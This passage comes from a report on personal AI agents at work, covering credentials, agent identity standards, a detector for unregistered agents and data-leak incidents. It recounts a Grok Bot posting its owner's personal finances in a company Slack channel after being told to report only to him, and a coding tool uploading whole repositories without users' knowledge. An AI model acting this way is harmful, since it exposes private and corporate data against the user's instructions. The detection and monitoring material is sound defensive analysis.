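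The weak point was the vendor's collection of tokens, which Vercel says potentially exposed hundreds of users across many organisations. Neither account contains any sign that an agent misbehaved or followed a malicious instruction. Unlike a lost phone, which exposes one employee's mail, a break-in at an agent vendor can expose the mail of everyone who clicked "Allow", including people whose employers have never heard of the vendor.

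### Passwords saved in the agent's browser

Many agents can also log in to websites through a browser, using a built-in password manager. The employee enters her work password once and approves the second factor if the site requires it. The agent then has an open session, usually kept in a cookie, a small file that lets the site recognise a logged-in browser. When the session expires, the agent can log in again, but the employee has to help if the site requires the second factor every time.

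This route has no scopes, so the agent can do whatever the employee can do on the site, which might include changing the mail-forwarding rules or connecting further apps. The site's logs record a login by the employee. An alert administrator might notice that the login came from a data centre, but the login does not have to identify the agent. Amazon, which has blocked Muse from its site, objects that Muse does not identify itself as a bot.

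The nearest precedent is the 2023 breach at Okta, whose software handles logins for other companies. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a company laptop. The username and password of a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person, were saved to that profile. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, wrote in November 2023 that an attacker had most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

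The service account could open customer support cases. Between 28 September and 17 October the attacker viewed files belonging to 134 Okta customers. Some of the files contained session tokens, which the attacker used to hijack five customers' sessions. Okta managed the laptop, but this did not protect the password once it had been copied to an account that Okta did not manage. Okta responded by blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops.

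The Okta employee may not have realised where the password was going. Someone who saves a work password in a hosted agent's browser does much the same thing on purpose, and the agent can't work without the password. Okta's fix would do little to prevent this, because the employee can set up the agent from a personal phone.

### API keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a username and password. An employee creates one in a service's settings, where it is often called a "personal access token", and pastes it into the agent. Programmers do this routinely, and it is often the quickest way to connect an agent to a service when the agent's vendor hasn't built a connection.

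Some services make the employee choose what the key can do and when it expires. Others issue keys that carry all of the employee's rights and last until somebody deletes them. GitHub offers both kinds. Its newer tokens can be limited to particular projects, while its older "classic" tokens can cover everything the employee can reach and need not expire, although GitHub removes any that go unused for a year.

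The service's logs may show which key was used for a request, but anyone who has the key can use it from any program. If an employee creates a key for a harmless script and later gives it to OpenClaw, the log entries may look identical. Keys are also easy to copy, and people tend to leave them in configuration files and chat messages. The Vercel attacker was after stored secrets of this kind. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, because a stolen key keeps working until the customer replaces it at the service that issued it.

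### Agents on the employee's own computer

A local agent may need no new credential. Programs on a laptop normally run with the rights of the person who started them, so OpenClaw can open the files its user can open. It can often also use the browser sessions and stored keys on the same machine. Mac users have to give extra permission for some protected folders, which Muse's Mac app can request as optional Full Disk Access, according to The Hacker News. AI browsers such as Dia have a milder form of this kind of access, since they read whatever pages the employee has open.

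A local agent is even harder for the mail service to distinguish from the employee than a hosted one is. Its requests come from her usual computer and IP address, often through a session she opened herself. Only software on the computer could tell the agent from the employee. Employers have such software on machines they manage, but usually not on home computers.

An attacker broke into LastPass, which makes a password manager, through an engineer's home computer. In August 2022 the attacker, who had already broken into the company once, began looking for the keys to its cloud storage. Only four engineers had access to them, The Stack reported, and the attacker targeted one of them at home. A flaw in a media program on the engineer's computer let the attacker install a keylogger, which records what a person types.

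The keylogger captured the engineer's master password "after the employee authenticated with MFA", according to a LastPass statement quoted by Computer Weekly. MFA, or multi-factor authentication, is an extra check meant to make a stolen password useless. The attacker opened the engineer's corporate vault and found the keys to LastPass's backups. The activity ran until 26 October, according to MakeUseOf, and LastPass noticed it through automated alerts from its cloud provider. The company later said its investigators had at first struggled to tell the attacker from the engineer because the attacker was using valid credentials.

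An employer would have the same difficulty with any agent that works through the employee's own sessions, even one that does only what the employee wants. The LastPass attacker had to break in to install software on the engineer's machine, whereas employees install OpenClaw themselves. An attacker could then have used the one-click flaw that its developers fixed in January 2026. No public case on the scale of LastPass began with a local agent, but OpenClaw is only a year old, and investigators may not always be able to tell when a breach began that way.

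### Giving the agent its own account

An employer can avoid much of this confusion by giving the agent its own account or credential, called an agent identity, so that logs and permissions distinguish the agent from the employee. Nylas, which sells email connections to software developers, contrasts this approach with "pointing an AI agent at a human's inbox" in *Agent Accounts*.

Microsoft has built the idea into Entra, the system that handles logins for Microsoft 365. Suppose a finance department wants an agent to deal with supplier invoices. In outline, the arrangement works as follows:

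1. An administrator or developer creates a blueprint in Entra that describes this type of agent.
2. Entra creates an identity for the individual agent from the blueprint.
3. The department names a human sponsor, perhaps the head of accounts, who answers for the agent and decides whether the company still needs it.
4. If the agent has to work with people, Entra can add a user account. The account has no password, and the agent reaches it through the identity from step 2.
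5. The administrator gives that account access to the invoices mailbox and to nothing else.

In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of "autopilot agents" with accounts like this. Each agent has its own email address, calendar, file storage, Teams access and place in the organisation chart. When the invoice agent writes to a supplier, the message comes from the agent's address and the log shows the agent's account. If something goes wrong, an administrator can disable that account without locking a person out of her work.

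OpenAI is moving in the same direction with its specialist Dots. It is working with Microsoft to let employers deploy them under Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents.

A separate account suits an agent whose job has its own mailbox. It suits a personal assistant less well, because the assistant's main purpose is to read its owner's mail, and for that it needs access to the employee's mailbox even if it has its own account. Microsoft Entra can handle this by letting a registered agent act on an employee's behalf, with tokens that identify both the agent and the employee. The employer then knows which agent sent a message, but the agent can still do a good deal of damage in the employee's name.

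None of this applies to an agent that logs in as the employee. If she types her password into Grok Bot's browser, Entra records a login by her. It has no agent identity to record because nobody created one, and the product works without one. With an ordinary OAuth grant, the employer can see which vendor's app has access, but the app still acts as the employee, and no named colleague has agreed to take responsibility for it.

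Agent identities therefore mostly help employers run company agents well. They could still reduce the number of personal agents if employers made a registered agent nearly as easy to get as an unregistered one.

### Standards for agent identity

Entra's agent accounts work inside Microsoft's system. An agent can carry its identity from one company's service to another's only if the services agree on a format, and OAuth already has part of such a format. A 2020 extension called token exchange lets a token name both the person whose rights it carries and the "actor" using them. A mail service that received such a token could log that a particular agent had sent a message for a particular employee. But each service still decides whether to issue these tokens and what to do with them.

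Two proposals from 2025 would change how an agent gets access. Engineers at the software company WSO2 drafted an extension to the OAuth standard in which the agent identifies itself before the consent screen appears, so that the user approves one specific agent and the resulting token names it. The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, took up a different proposal that Okta promotes as Cross App Access. In that proposal, the employer's login system confirms the employee's identity to the service the agent's app would connect to, and the employer's policy determines whether the app may connect. The employee doesn't see a consent screen.

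This second proposal is more useful to employers because it moves the decision from the employee to the company. Microsoft's new default does much the same, but the proposal would work across services from different makers. It would have little effect on a consumer agent on a private account, because the agent's vendor has no reason to consult the employer's login system.

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, and asked for comments by 2 April. The centre asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions back to a person, and whether existing standards such as OAuth would be enough. It proposed a demonstration project, mainly for agents that organisations deploy themselves. The paper set no requirements that an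 employer could hold a vendor to.

Agents that use a browser need a different method, because a login page has no field for an actor. Another IETF group has been working on Web Bot Auth, in which an automated browser signs its requests with a cryptographic key and the website checks the signature against a published key. A mail service could use this to recognise Muse even when Muse logs in with the employee's password. But Meta would have to add the signatures, and an agent whose maker left them out would still look like the employee.

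## Finding agents that nobody registered

Until agents reliably identify themselves, an employer that wants to know which ones its staff use has to look for them. Employers have looked for phones and cloud services mainly through enrolment records, network logs and cloud-access monitoring, but all three methods have larger gaps when used to find agents.

### How employers found phones and cloud services

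A mobile device management server keeps a list of enrolled phones, usually with each phone's user, model and operating system version. The list omits phones that nobody enrolled. Employers could find some of these through the mail server, because a phone that synchronised work mail through Microsoft's Exchange left an entry there even if its owner had never enrolled it. An administrator could look for phones that had an entry on the mail server but were not on the enrolment list. An unenrolled phone appeared in neither place if its owner read work mail only in the phone's web browser.

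The stricter solution was to admit only enrolled devices and monitor them. Jason Martin, co-founder of the security company Permiso, recommends this in IT Brew's *Shadow AI and personal devices could create network insecurity*, but adds, "I don't see that happening everywhere."

Companies could find unenrolled devices in their network logs if the devices joined the office network. A phone on mobile data did not appear in those logs. Phones now also hide their real hardware address from Wi-Fi networks by default, which makes it harder to match a log entry to a known phone.

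Employers bought cloud access security brokers to find unapproved cloud services. The brokers compare web traffic with a catalogue of known services, so a company might learn that 300 of its employees were using Dropbox. Microsoft's version covers more than 31,000 applications and has categories for generative AI, but it can't discover an application missing from the catalogue.

Canale and Soulis explain why this works less well for agents. The logs show a connection to a service but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an employee's own script look the same if both use OpenAI's models. The monitoring misses laptops outside the office unless they run software that routes their traffic through it. A language model that runs on the laptop needs no outside connection. Encrypted Client Hello, an encryption standard published in March 2026, can hide the name of the service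 a program is contacting.

Software inventories list what is installed on each managed computer, but a working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer. The inventory will then show only that the computer has Python. Microsoft's Defender security software now also looks for particular local agents, such as OpenClaw, while they run, but an employee's home-made agent has no product name to look for.

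### Why an agent looks like ordinary software

Security products often catch unknown malware by what it does. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer between messages, but in November 2026 Canale and Soulis argued that this pattern is not distinctive enough to identify agents this way.

A script can work as an agent by querying a language model for instructions every few seconds and passing the answers to a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands. If the model's address is replaced with that of a public library of software packages, the script still opens one encrypted connection, contacts that address on the same schedule and runs commands in the same shell, but it is ordinary automation and involves no AI. Canale and Soulis call this second program the agent's behavioural twin.

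Each program is described by two sets of features. Its behavioural features, β, include which programs it starts and how often it connects. Its identity features, ι, are the names of the software and of the services it contacts. An agent and a harmless program are twins if they have the same β but different ι. A detector that uses only β must classify twins the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless program.

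Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial. The argument depends on how common it is for other programs to behave almost like agents, and on a programmer's computer it is very common. The command "npm install", which adds packages to a project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and can run installation scripts in a shell. Code editors do something similar all day.

The argument doesn't rule out behavioural methods that use timing. A model's answer usually arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of that stream. A detector that measured this timing might separate agents from their twins, but Canale and Soulis tested only simpler rules.

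### What the detector combines

Their own program, Agent Detector, is free and runs on Windows. An employer installs it through Microsoft's device management service, Intune, so it depends on the same enrolment that phones needed. It scans each laptop once an hour, in roughly these steps:

1. It lists the running programs and their open connections.
2. It works out which service is at the other end of each connection. Windows briefly remembers which names it has looked up and which numerical addresses they led to, a record called the DNS cache. The detector compares these names with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. Anthropic also publishes address ranges that only its own service uses, so a connection to one of those needs no name.
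3. If a program is connected to a model, the detector checks whether that program has started a shell or something similar. A program that does both is a probable agent.
4. It looks for installed software, settings and traces of past use that match 39 known tools.
5. It grades its confidence in each finding. If an unapproved tool reaches medium or high confidence, the employee gets a notice and has to acknowledge it.

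The detector checks a program's behaviour only after finding some evidence that the program uses a model, so an ordinary "npm install" should not set it off. It doesn't read prompts or documents, and it doesn't block anything. The notice reappears at every scan until the agent is gone. Canale and Soulis chose notices because, like van der Meulen, they expect blocking to lead employees to hide their use of agents, but they did not test this. An employer would have to check what local law allows before monitoring staff this way.

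### The test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads, and ran the whole set five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. Most of the agents kept a connection to a real AI service and sent harmless commands to a shell. They used invalid keys, so the services rejected every request and no model was involved. The AI components were software that is not an agent by itself, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five common programming tasks and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting.

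For comparison, they tried three simpler detectors on the same programs. These are the results with ordinary user rights, counting whatever happened in most of the five runs:

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
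| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install", but missed the agent that used a model on the laptop and the one that controlled a browser and had no shell. The list of program names could not detect the synthetic agents, because they had no product names, but it did detect real AI tools on the same laptop.

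Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it would do at a company. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights the program found 11 of the 12 in most runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected it after it failed on some of the same cases. One early version flagged the harmless script, and the next missed all four agents whose AI providers share their network addresses with other companies. With only 12 agents in the test, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of 74 percent.

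An AI coding agent ran the tests. In a first run, the detector correctly attributed one of the test programs to that agent. This spoiled the experiment, so Canale and Soulis had to change how the test programs started.

### What an hourly scan misses

In the main test, each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. At a company, the scan might run 50 minutes later, when the evidence may be gone.

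The DNS cache keeps a name for only one to five minutes with the providers tested. An agent that holds the same connection open doesn't look the name up again, so the detector can't identify the address once the name expires. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss such an agent. Canale and Soulis measured this with agents connected to four providers that use shared addresses. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes and repeated the experiment three times. All the agents stayed connected throughout, but the detector could identify none of the connections after 295 seconds. OpenAI's names lasted a minute at most, and in one repetition the detector never linked the connection to OpenAI.

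Agents that connect only now and then are also hard to catch. One synthetic agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The detector found it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. That agent used Anthropic's dedicated addresses, which the detector can identify without the DNS cache. With a provider on shared addresses, the detector would also have to catch one of the agent's brief shell commands at the same moment, which happened in only four of the 40 scans.

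The detector completely missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, one inside a Linux system running on the Windows laptop, and one that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the catalogue. An employer could catch short-lived agents by continuously recording every program start and name lookup, as some security products already do, but it would have to store and search far more data about its staff.

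These results are most useful for deciding where to look. They don't show what share of agents an employer would find, because the test used one laptop and no real agents doing real work. Canale and Soulis propose a trial across a company's laptops as the next step.

### Agents on a vendor's computer

Canale and Soulis leave out agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud, including the most popular personal agents of 2026. If an employee connects Muse to the work inbox from a private phone, the work laptop runs no new program and opens no new connection, so even a perfect detector on the laptop would find nothing. An inventory can list Muse's Mac app on a managed Mac, but an employee without the app may still be using Muse. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, found that two weeks after the launch, security teams had no central view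 of what Muse could reach.

The work account is a better place to look. The company's Google or Microsoft console lists OAuth grants, much as the mail server listed phones earlier, and an entry appears whether or not the employee told anyone. An administrator can search the list for the names of agent vendors and then for any unfamiliar app with permission to read mail.

The administrator still has to interpret the list. Someone who registers their own client for OpenClaw chooses its name and could call it "Calendar helper". A grant to ChatGPT may not show whether the employee asks it occasional questions or has a Dot reading the inbox all night. An employee who automatically forwards work mail to a private mailbox and connects the agent there creates no grant at the company, so the administrator would have to look for the forwarding rule.

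If the agent uses a saved password, there is no grant either, and the employer has only login records that name the employee. The pattern of use may still reveal the agent. A login from a cloud data centre at three in the morning, followed by inbox checks every 15 minutes, is unusual for a person.

But this also judges by behaviour, so it has the same problem as the behavioural rules on the laptop. An employee who uses a private VPN may also appear to log in from a data centre, and an ordinary mail program also checks the inbox on a schedule. The employer needs to know whose computer is logging in. If vendors published the addresses that their agents log in from, as Anthropic does for its model service, an employer could search its login records for them. Without such a list, an unusual login is mainly a reason to ask the employee.

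### How many employees use personal agents

Interviews at 27 organisations found no unapproved agents, while a security company's data showed Muse at 39 percent of companies within six weeks of its launch. Most of the difference between these two main sources probably comes from their dates and from what each method could detect.

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people at Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described unapproved AI use as common, and one put it at "close to 80 or 90%" of people. They were talking about chatbots ("It's just chat", one explained), and several said they had no unapproved agents.

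The last interview took place about four months before Grok Bot came out and five months before Muse did. OpenClaw was already available. Fortune (2026) reported that it went viral in February and that researchers found more than 30,000 copies exposed on the internet within weeks, but some interviews took place before then. Operators of power and water systems are also more cautious than most employers, so the result would be a poor guide to an advertising agency, even in the same months.

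The interviewees may also have missed agents in their organisations. Most were executives or senior managers, and only one held a security and risk post. Their monitoring tools were good at finding uploads to chatbots, and one organisation recorded more than 1,300 data-loss alerts in a month. But a hosted agent that reads mail through a grant uploads nothing from the laptop, so these tools could miss it. One interviewee said that employees had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and that the organisation learned of them only when their builders wanted to share them. Another warned that if a ban moved AI use to personal devices, "we can't see it at all".

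Other evidence suggests that managers underestimate AI use, which fits the surveys of hidden use. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* cites research by the security vendor ThreatDown in which organisations guessed that about a third of their employees used AI tools day to day, while the actual median was 58 percent. According to Security Magazine, 51 percent of organisations in a report by another vendor, Pathlock, were unsure whether they knew of all the AI agents in their systems. So the interviews are good evidence that unapproved agents were not a visible problem at these organisations by April 2026, but weak evidence that there were none.

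The higher figures come from Jazz, a company that sells software to prevent data leaks. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Muse "touched corporate data" at 6 percent of companies on its launch day and at 39 percent within six weeks. Dots reached 18 percent in two weeks. Muse also spread quickly among the public, with 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Columbus cites.

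Jazz's percentages are of companies, not employees. One employee using Muse with a work file is presumably enough for a company of 5,000 to count. A figure of 39 percent of companies could therefore mean that very few employees were using Muse, or a great many. TMCnet (2026) describes a report by another vendor, Nudge Security, that explicitly uses the same kind of unit.

Lorica gives neither the number of companies in the sample nor a definition of "touched corporate data". Pulse 2.0's *Jazz* reported in March 2026 that Jazz's software was running in "dozens" of production environments. If the sample was 50 companies, 6 percent would be three companies, and the 39 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if Jazz had picked the companies at random. Jazz presumably counted its own customers, who may differ from other employers because they had bought a product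 for monitoring sensitive data.

The missing definition matters more, because "touched" could cover anything from pasting one paragraph into Muse to giving it the whole mailbox. Jazz collects data partly through software on employees' computers, according to SecurityBrief Asia. That kind of software could detect the Mac app or a file uploaded in the browser, but it would probably miss a mailbox an employee connected from a phone. Jazz's count may therefore include trivial uses and omit some of the most serious ones.

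The 18 percent figure for Dots is an even less clear measure of unapproved use. Dots arrived inside ChatGPT, which 85 percent of the companies had already approved, so some of the Dots that Jazz counted may have been company agents. But OpenAI switched Dots on by default for Enterprise customers only after the two weeks ended in mid-October, so that change can't explain the figure.

By late October 2026, many companies probably had at least one employee who had used Muse with work material. How many employees had given an agent standing access to a work account can't be determined from the published figures. An employer can estimate that number for its own staff by counting the grants in its console, but the count will miss agents that use passwords or run locally.

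### Could unapproved agents multiply?

Canale and Soulis also argue that the number of users may understate the problem, because agents leave behind "artifacts", such as a script that copies invoices every night or a connection to a customer database. Some artifacts call a language model themselves and could create more artifacts without anyone asking them to.

Their model follows the number of unapproved artifacts from month to month:

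artifacts next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × artifacts this month + ρ × agent users

Here, each employee with an agent creates ρ artifacts a month, and each artifact that is itself an agent creates σ artifacts a month. The share of artifacts that are agents is φ, and δ is the share that the employer removes or employees abandon each month. The total levels off if δ is larger than σφ, but if δ is smaller, the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

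Canale and Soulis illustrate this with ρ = 0.5, or one new artifact per user every two months, and their other figures imply that σφ = 0.10. If every employee used an agent from the first month, and there were no artifacts at the start, the formula would give these numbers of artifacts per employee:

| Removed or abandoned each month (δ) | Monthly multiplier (1 − δ + σφ) | After one year | After five years | In the long run |
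|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 0.95 | 4.6 | 9.5 | Levels off at 10 |
| 5 percent | 1.05 | 8.0 | 177 | Grows without limit |

Even in its stable case, the model ends with ten times as many unapproved tools as it gives for shadow IT without agents. An employer would therefore have to limit how many of these tools its employees' agents create, as well as remove them faster.

The model is a theoretical argument and isn't based on measurements. Canale and Soulis chose the values to show the two outcomes, and they don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ, the most important number. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits that would stop anyone from keeping 177 invoice scripts, such as computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks.

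The threshold seems most relevant to programmers, whose agents write and run software all day. An assistant that only sorts one person's mail may never create another agent, which would make σφ close to zero, well below the threshold. The assistant could still leave a few forgotten automations behind, and if they run on the vendor's computer, the employer is unlikely to find them by scanning laptops.

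## Keeping work data apart from personal data

After an employer finds an agent, it still has to worry about where the agent sends the data it reads. On phones, employers solved much of this problem with work containers. Data normally passes between phone apps through a few functions, such as copying and sharing, and either the operating system or the app can block the transfer. An agent connected to several accounts moves data between them without using any of those functions.

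### How work containers operate

Android's work profile grew out of a feature that lets several people share one device. It operates as follows:

1. The employee starts the enrolment, and Android creates a second profile next to the personal one, with its own storage and encryption keys.
2. The employer's management app takes control of the new profile and installs approved apps there. The phone may now have two copies of Gmail, and a small briefcase marks the work copy.
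3. Android treats the two copies as if they belonged to different people. If the personal copy tries to open the work copy's files, Android refuses.
4. Text and files can cross only through functions that Android runs itself, such as the clipboard and the share menu, and Android applies the employer's rules there. A common rule lets employees paste personal text into work apps but not work text into personal ones.
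5. A selective wipe deletes the whole work profile.

Apple's User Enrollment achieves something similar without a second copy of each app. The employee adds a work account issued by the employer, and the iPhone creates a separate encrypted storage area for work data. Apps that the employer installs count as managed, and the employer can block documents from passing from them to personal apps. The same rule can cover copying and pasting. Apple's Notes app can hold both work and personal data because it keeps each account's notes separate.

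App protection rules work even if the device isn't enrolled. When an employee signs in to Microsoft's Outlook app with a work account, Outlook downloads the employer's rules and treats everything from that account as work data. If she copies a sentence from a work email, she can paste it into Teams, which follows the same rules, but not into WhatsApp. The rules don't apply to a private mailbox in the same app.

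All three methods stop an employee from saving a customer file to a private Dropbox by mistake, and they keep malicious personal apps from accessing work files. Employers can often block screenshots of work apps as well. But none of the methods stopped anyone from photographing the screen with another phone, retyping a price list or reading it aloud. Employers could accept this because copying by hand is slow and people rarely do it by accident.

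A container also protects only the phone's copy of the mailbox. A hosted agent reads the original on the mail provider's servers.

### Data loss prevention

Many employers also use data loss prevention software to check outgoing email, browser uploads and files copied to USB sticks. It might look for 16 digits that pass the arithmetic check built into payment card numbers, for a "confidential" label, or for passages from a document that the employer has registered. It can then block the transfer or warn the employee.

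An agent can get around this without being designed to. A hosted agent with an OAuth grant uploads nothing from the laptop, and it tends to pass on what it has read as a summary instead of a copy. A file of card numbers is easy to recognise, but a sentence such as "we could go down to 4 percent on the Leeds contract" has no distinctive pattern and might do more damage if leaked.

### Why an agent mixes the data again

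Much of a personal agent's value comes from combining sources. An employee who asks her agent to find a free evening to see friends wants it to check both her work and private calendars, which an agent confined to a work container couldn't do. Work and personal data therefore both end up in the agent's connections, working files and memory.

Work and personal data can mix in Grok Bot, made by SpaceXSI (formerly SpaceXAI). According to the company's documentation, *Use the computer and apps*, all of a user's Bots share browser sessions, files and command-line credentials on one cloud computer. Connected apps are "account-wide", so a mailbox that the user connects for one Bot is available to all of them. Someone with two Notion workspaces can label them "work" and "personal", but every Bot can still open both, because the labels only help the user tell a Bot which one to use.

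The Bots also keep memories and preferences between tasks, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot*. An employee could set up one Bot for work and another for her family, and they would look separate because each has its own name and chat. But SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* warns, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary."

SpaceXSI strictly isolates each user's computer from those of other users, which protects customers from one another but doesn't separate an employee's work data from her personal data. SpaceXAI announced the enterprise version with a separate computer for each Bot. However, the *Grok Bot security FAQ* from Cursor, which provides Grok Bot's accounts, describes one computer per user, shared by that user's Bots, and recommends creating another Cursor user for any work that needs its own computer. An employer should check which arrangement it is getting.

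### The bank report in the company Slack

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, used a Grok Bot as a personal "CFO". Mac gave the agent read-only access to his own bank accounts and asked for a monthly report. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents that he had named "My Personal Exec Team".

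On its first monthly run, apparently on 1 October 2026, the agent posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company Slack. The report contained his personal balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified*, adds that it also detailed a home gym in a barn, down to the septic tank drains. Mac's head of product messaged him, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance.

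No attacker was involved, and the agent did nothing that its permissions didn't allow. The report could reach Slack for these reasons:

1. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents. Because connections belong to the account, the "CFO" could use it too.
2. His bank connection was read-only. This stopped the agent from moving money but put no limit on where it could send the figures.
3. He had specified the destination only in words. The agent apparently confused the name of the group chat with the similar name of the Slack channel.
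4. Grok Bot's Slack connection posts as the user, in any channel where that user can post. Slack accepted the report as an ordinary message from Mac.

If the "CFO" had lacked access to Slack, the same confusion would probably have produced an error message. Mac responded by disconnecting everything, including Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services.

The story comes from Mac's own posts and screenshots of his exchange with the Bot, but SpaceXSI's documentation describes the same shared connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer. The shared connections seem the more likely cause, because SpaceXSI keeps the credentials for connected apps off that computer. Giving each Bot its own computer would therefore not have prevented the leak unless each Bot also had its own list of connected apps.

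An approval step might help keep work and personal data apart. Grok Bot has an AI reviewer that lets most actions run and asks the user about the rest. Users can add rules in plain words, and an "Ask first" rule for Slack posts should always stop the Bot until they answer. For scheduled work, though, the question expires after 30 minutes. A report scheduled to post at three in the morning would never go out because its owner would be asleep, and the owner might soon delete the rule.

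### Work data in personal places

Heaton points out that an agent could carry work information into a personal channel just as easily. Suppose a sales manager connects her work mailbox and her private messages to one agent. She asks it to post a summary of customer negotiations every Friday in a work channel named "Team", but she also belongs to a football chat named "The Team". One Friday the agent posts the summary in the football chat, including the lowest price each customer might get.

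A work container on her phone would have stopped her from pasting the Outlook text into the football chat, but the agent doesn't use her phone. Mac found out about his leak because a colleague saw it. In her case, the football players might not realise what they had read, and the employer's records would show only that a connected app had read some mail, as it did every Friday.

Work data can also leak because an employee connects the right app to the wrong account. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* describes an employer that has approved the connection between Slack and Anthropic's assistant Claude:

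1. The employee has a company Claude account and a private one, perhaps open in two browser windows.
2. She starts connecting Slack in the private one, by mistake or on purpose.
3. Slack asks for her consent. The screen looks the same whichever Claude account she is using.
4. She clicks "Allow", and Anthropic's servers store the access token under her private account.

Slack can't warn her, because Anthropic's servers identify themselves to Slack the same way for every customer. The administrator's list of connected apps doesn't help either, since the approved app and the private one are the same app. Her private chats can now draw on company messages, and those chats stay in her account after she leaves the job. The company's contract with Anthropic, including any promise not to train models on company data, doesn't cover them.

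Bold Security concludes that employers need to monitor employees' computers, and it sells software that does this. Such monitoring could catch a mistake on a work laptop but not one on a private phone. The underlying finding doesn't depend on the product, though, and anyone with two Claude accounts could check it by comparing the consent screens. Cross App Access, a proposal that lets an employer's login system approve connections, should help if the employer also blocks connections approved through the ordinary consent screen, because a private Claude account has no company login.

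### Uploads that nobody asked for

An agent's software can also send data to its maker without the user's knowledge. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, was copying entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. This was apparently far more data than the tool needed to answer a coding request, and it may have included API keys, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

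One user ran Grok Build in his home directory, the folder that holds most of a person's files. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes his list of what the tool uploaded, which included his documents, photos, videos and password manager database. A work container on his phone would not have protected files on his computer. SpaceXAI disabled the uploads and promised to delete the data, but developers still had to consider replacing any keys the tool had uploaded.

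In such cases, the employer depends on the vendor to limit the damage. Pape (2026) reports in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that the community bank whose employee uploaded customer records to an unapproved AI app said it reached the vendor before a model could train on the records. When a phone was lost, by contrast, employers could send the wipe command themselves.

### The apps that Grok built

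An agent can also put work data into something it makes. SpaceXSI's chat assistant Grok can build a small web app from a typed description. This feature, which became available on all the company's plans in August 2026, is called Grok Build but is separate from the coding tool of the same name. *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Claroc found 37,571 of these apps online, and that anyone could open 35,578 of them without signing in.

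Most of the open apps were games, landing pages and calculators, and their makers may well have wanted strangers to use them. About one in ten contained internal business data or personal data. Claroc rated roughly 2 percent, or about 700 apps, as serious. These included an intensive care briefing on a single patient and a contractor's timesheet with every employee's password in its code. Claroc could identify 30 outside organisations whose data was exposed, including six Fortune 500 companies. Staff at X and SpaceXSI had built 24 of the open apps, one of which contained a confidential advertising proposal to a US federal agency.

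SpaceXSI told users at the launch that they decide who can open an app. This is correct, but in the paid account that Claroc tested, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. An employee might not realize that people she never sent the link to can also find the app. Each app has its own web address, which a visitor's computer looks up in the internet's directory of names. Some companies collect these lookups and let customers search them. Claroc found app addresses with common methods of this kind, so even a hard-to-guess address gave little protection once somebody had opened the app.

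Claroc's method could overstate the share of apps that are open, because apps that only their owners can use get fewer lookups and are harder to find. The number of serious exposures is an estimate, but it doesn't depend on that share. OpenAI's equivalent builder set a new app to "Only me" when Claroc tried it, so the danger comes largely from a default that SpaceXSI could change.

Changing the default would not fix flaws in the apps' own code. Claroc published two test apps with invented data. The first had no sign-in, and a visitor could add entries to its contact list. The second was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok gave it a sign-in page, but the code added each visitor to the team before checking whether they belonged. An uninvited account could read the whole list, change one record and delete another.

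Other makers' products have the same problem. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with four other tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. That is 1.3 percent, but the two companies probably defined sensitive data differently, so their figures don't show which tools are safer. Both counts include apps that people asked for. An agent that builds tools unprompted might publish some that its user has forgotten or never knew about.

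### Testing what agents disclose

Researchers test for this kind of mistake using contextual integrity, an idea from the philosophy of privacy. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that this means judging a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. Those norms depend on the type of information, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. An employee's agent may tell a client that the employee is away on Tuesday, but not that she is in hospital. A work container can't make this distinction because it separates data only by app.

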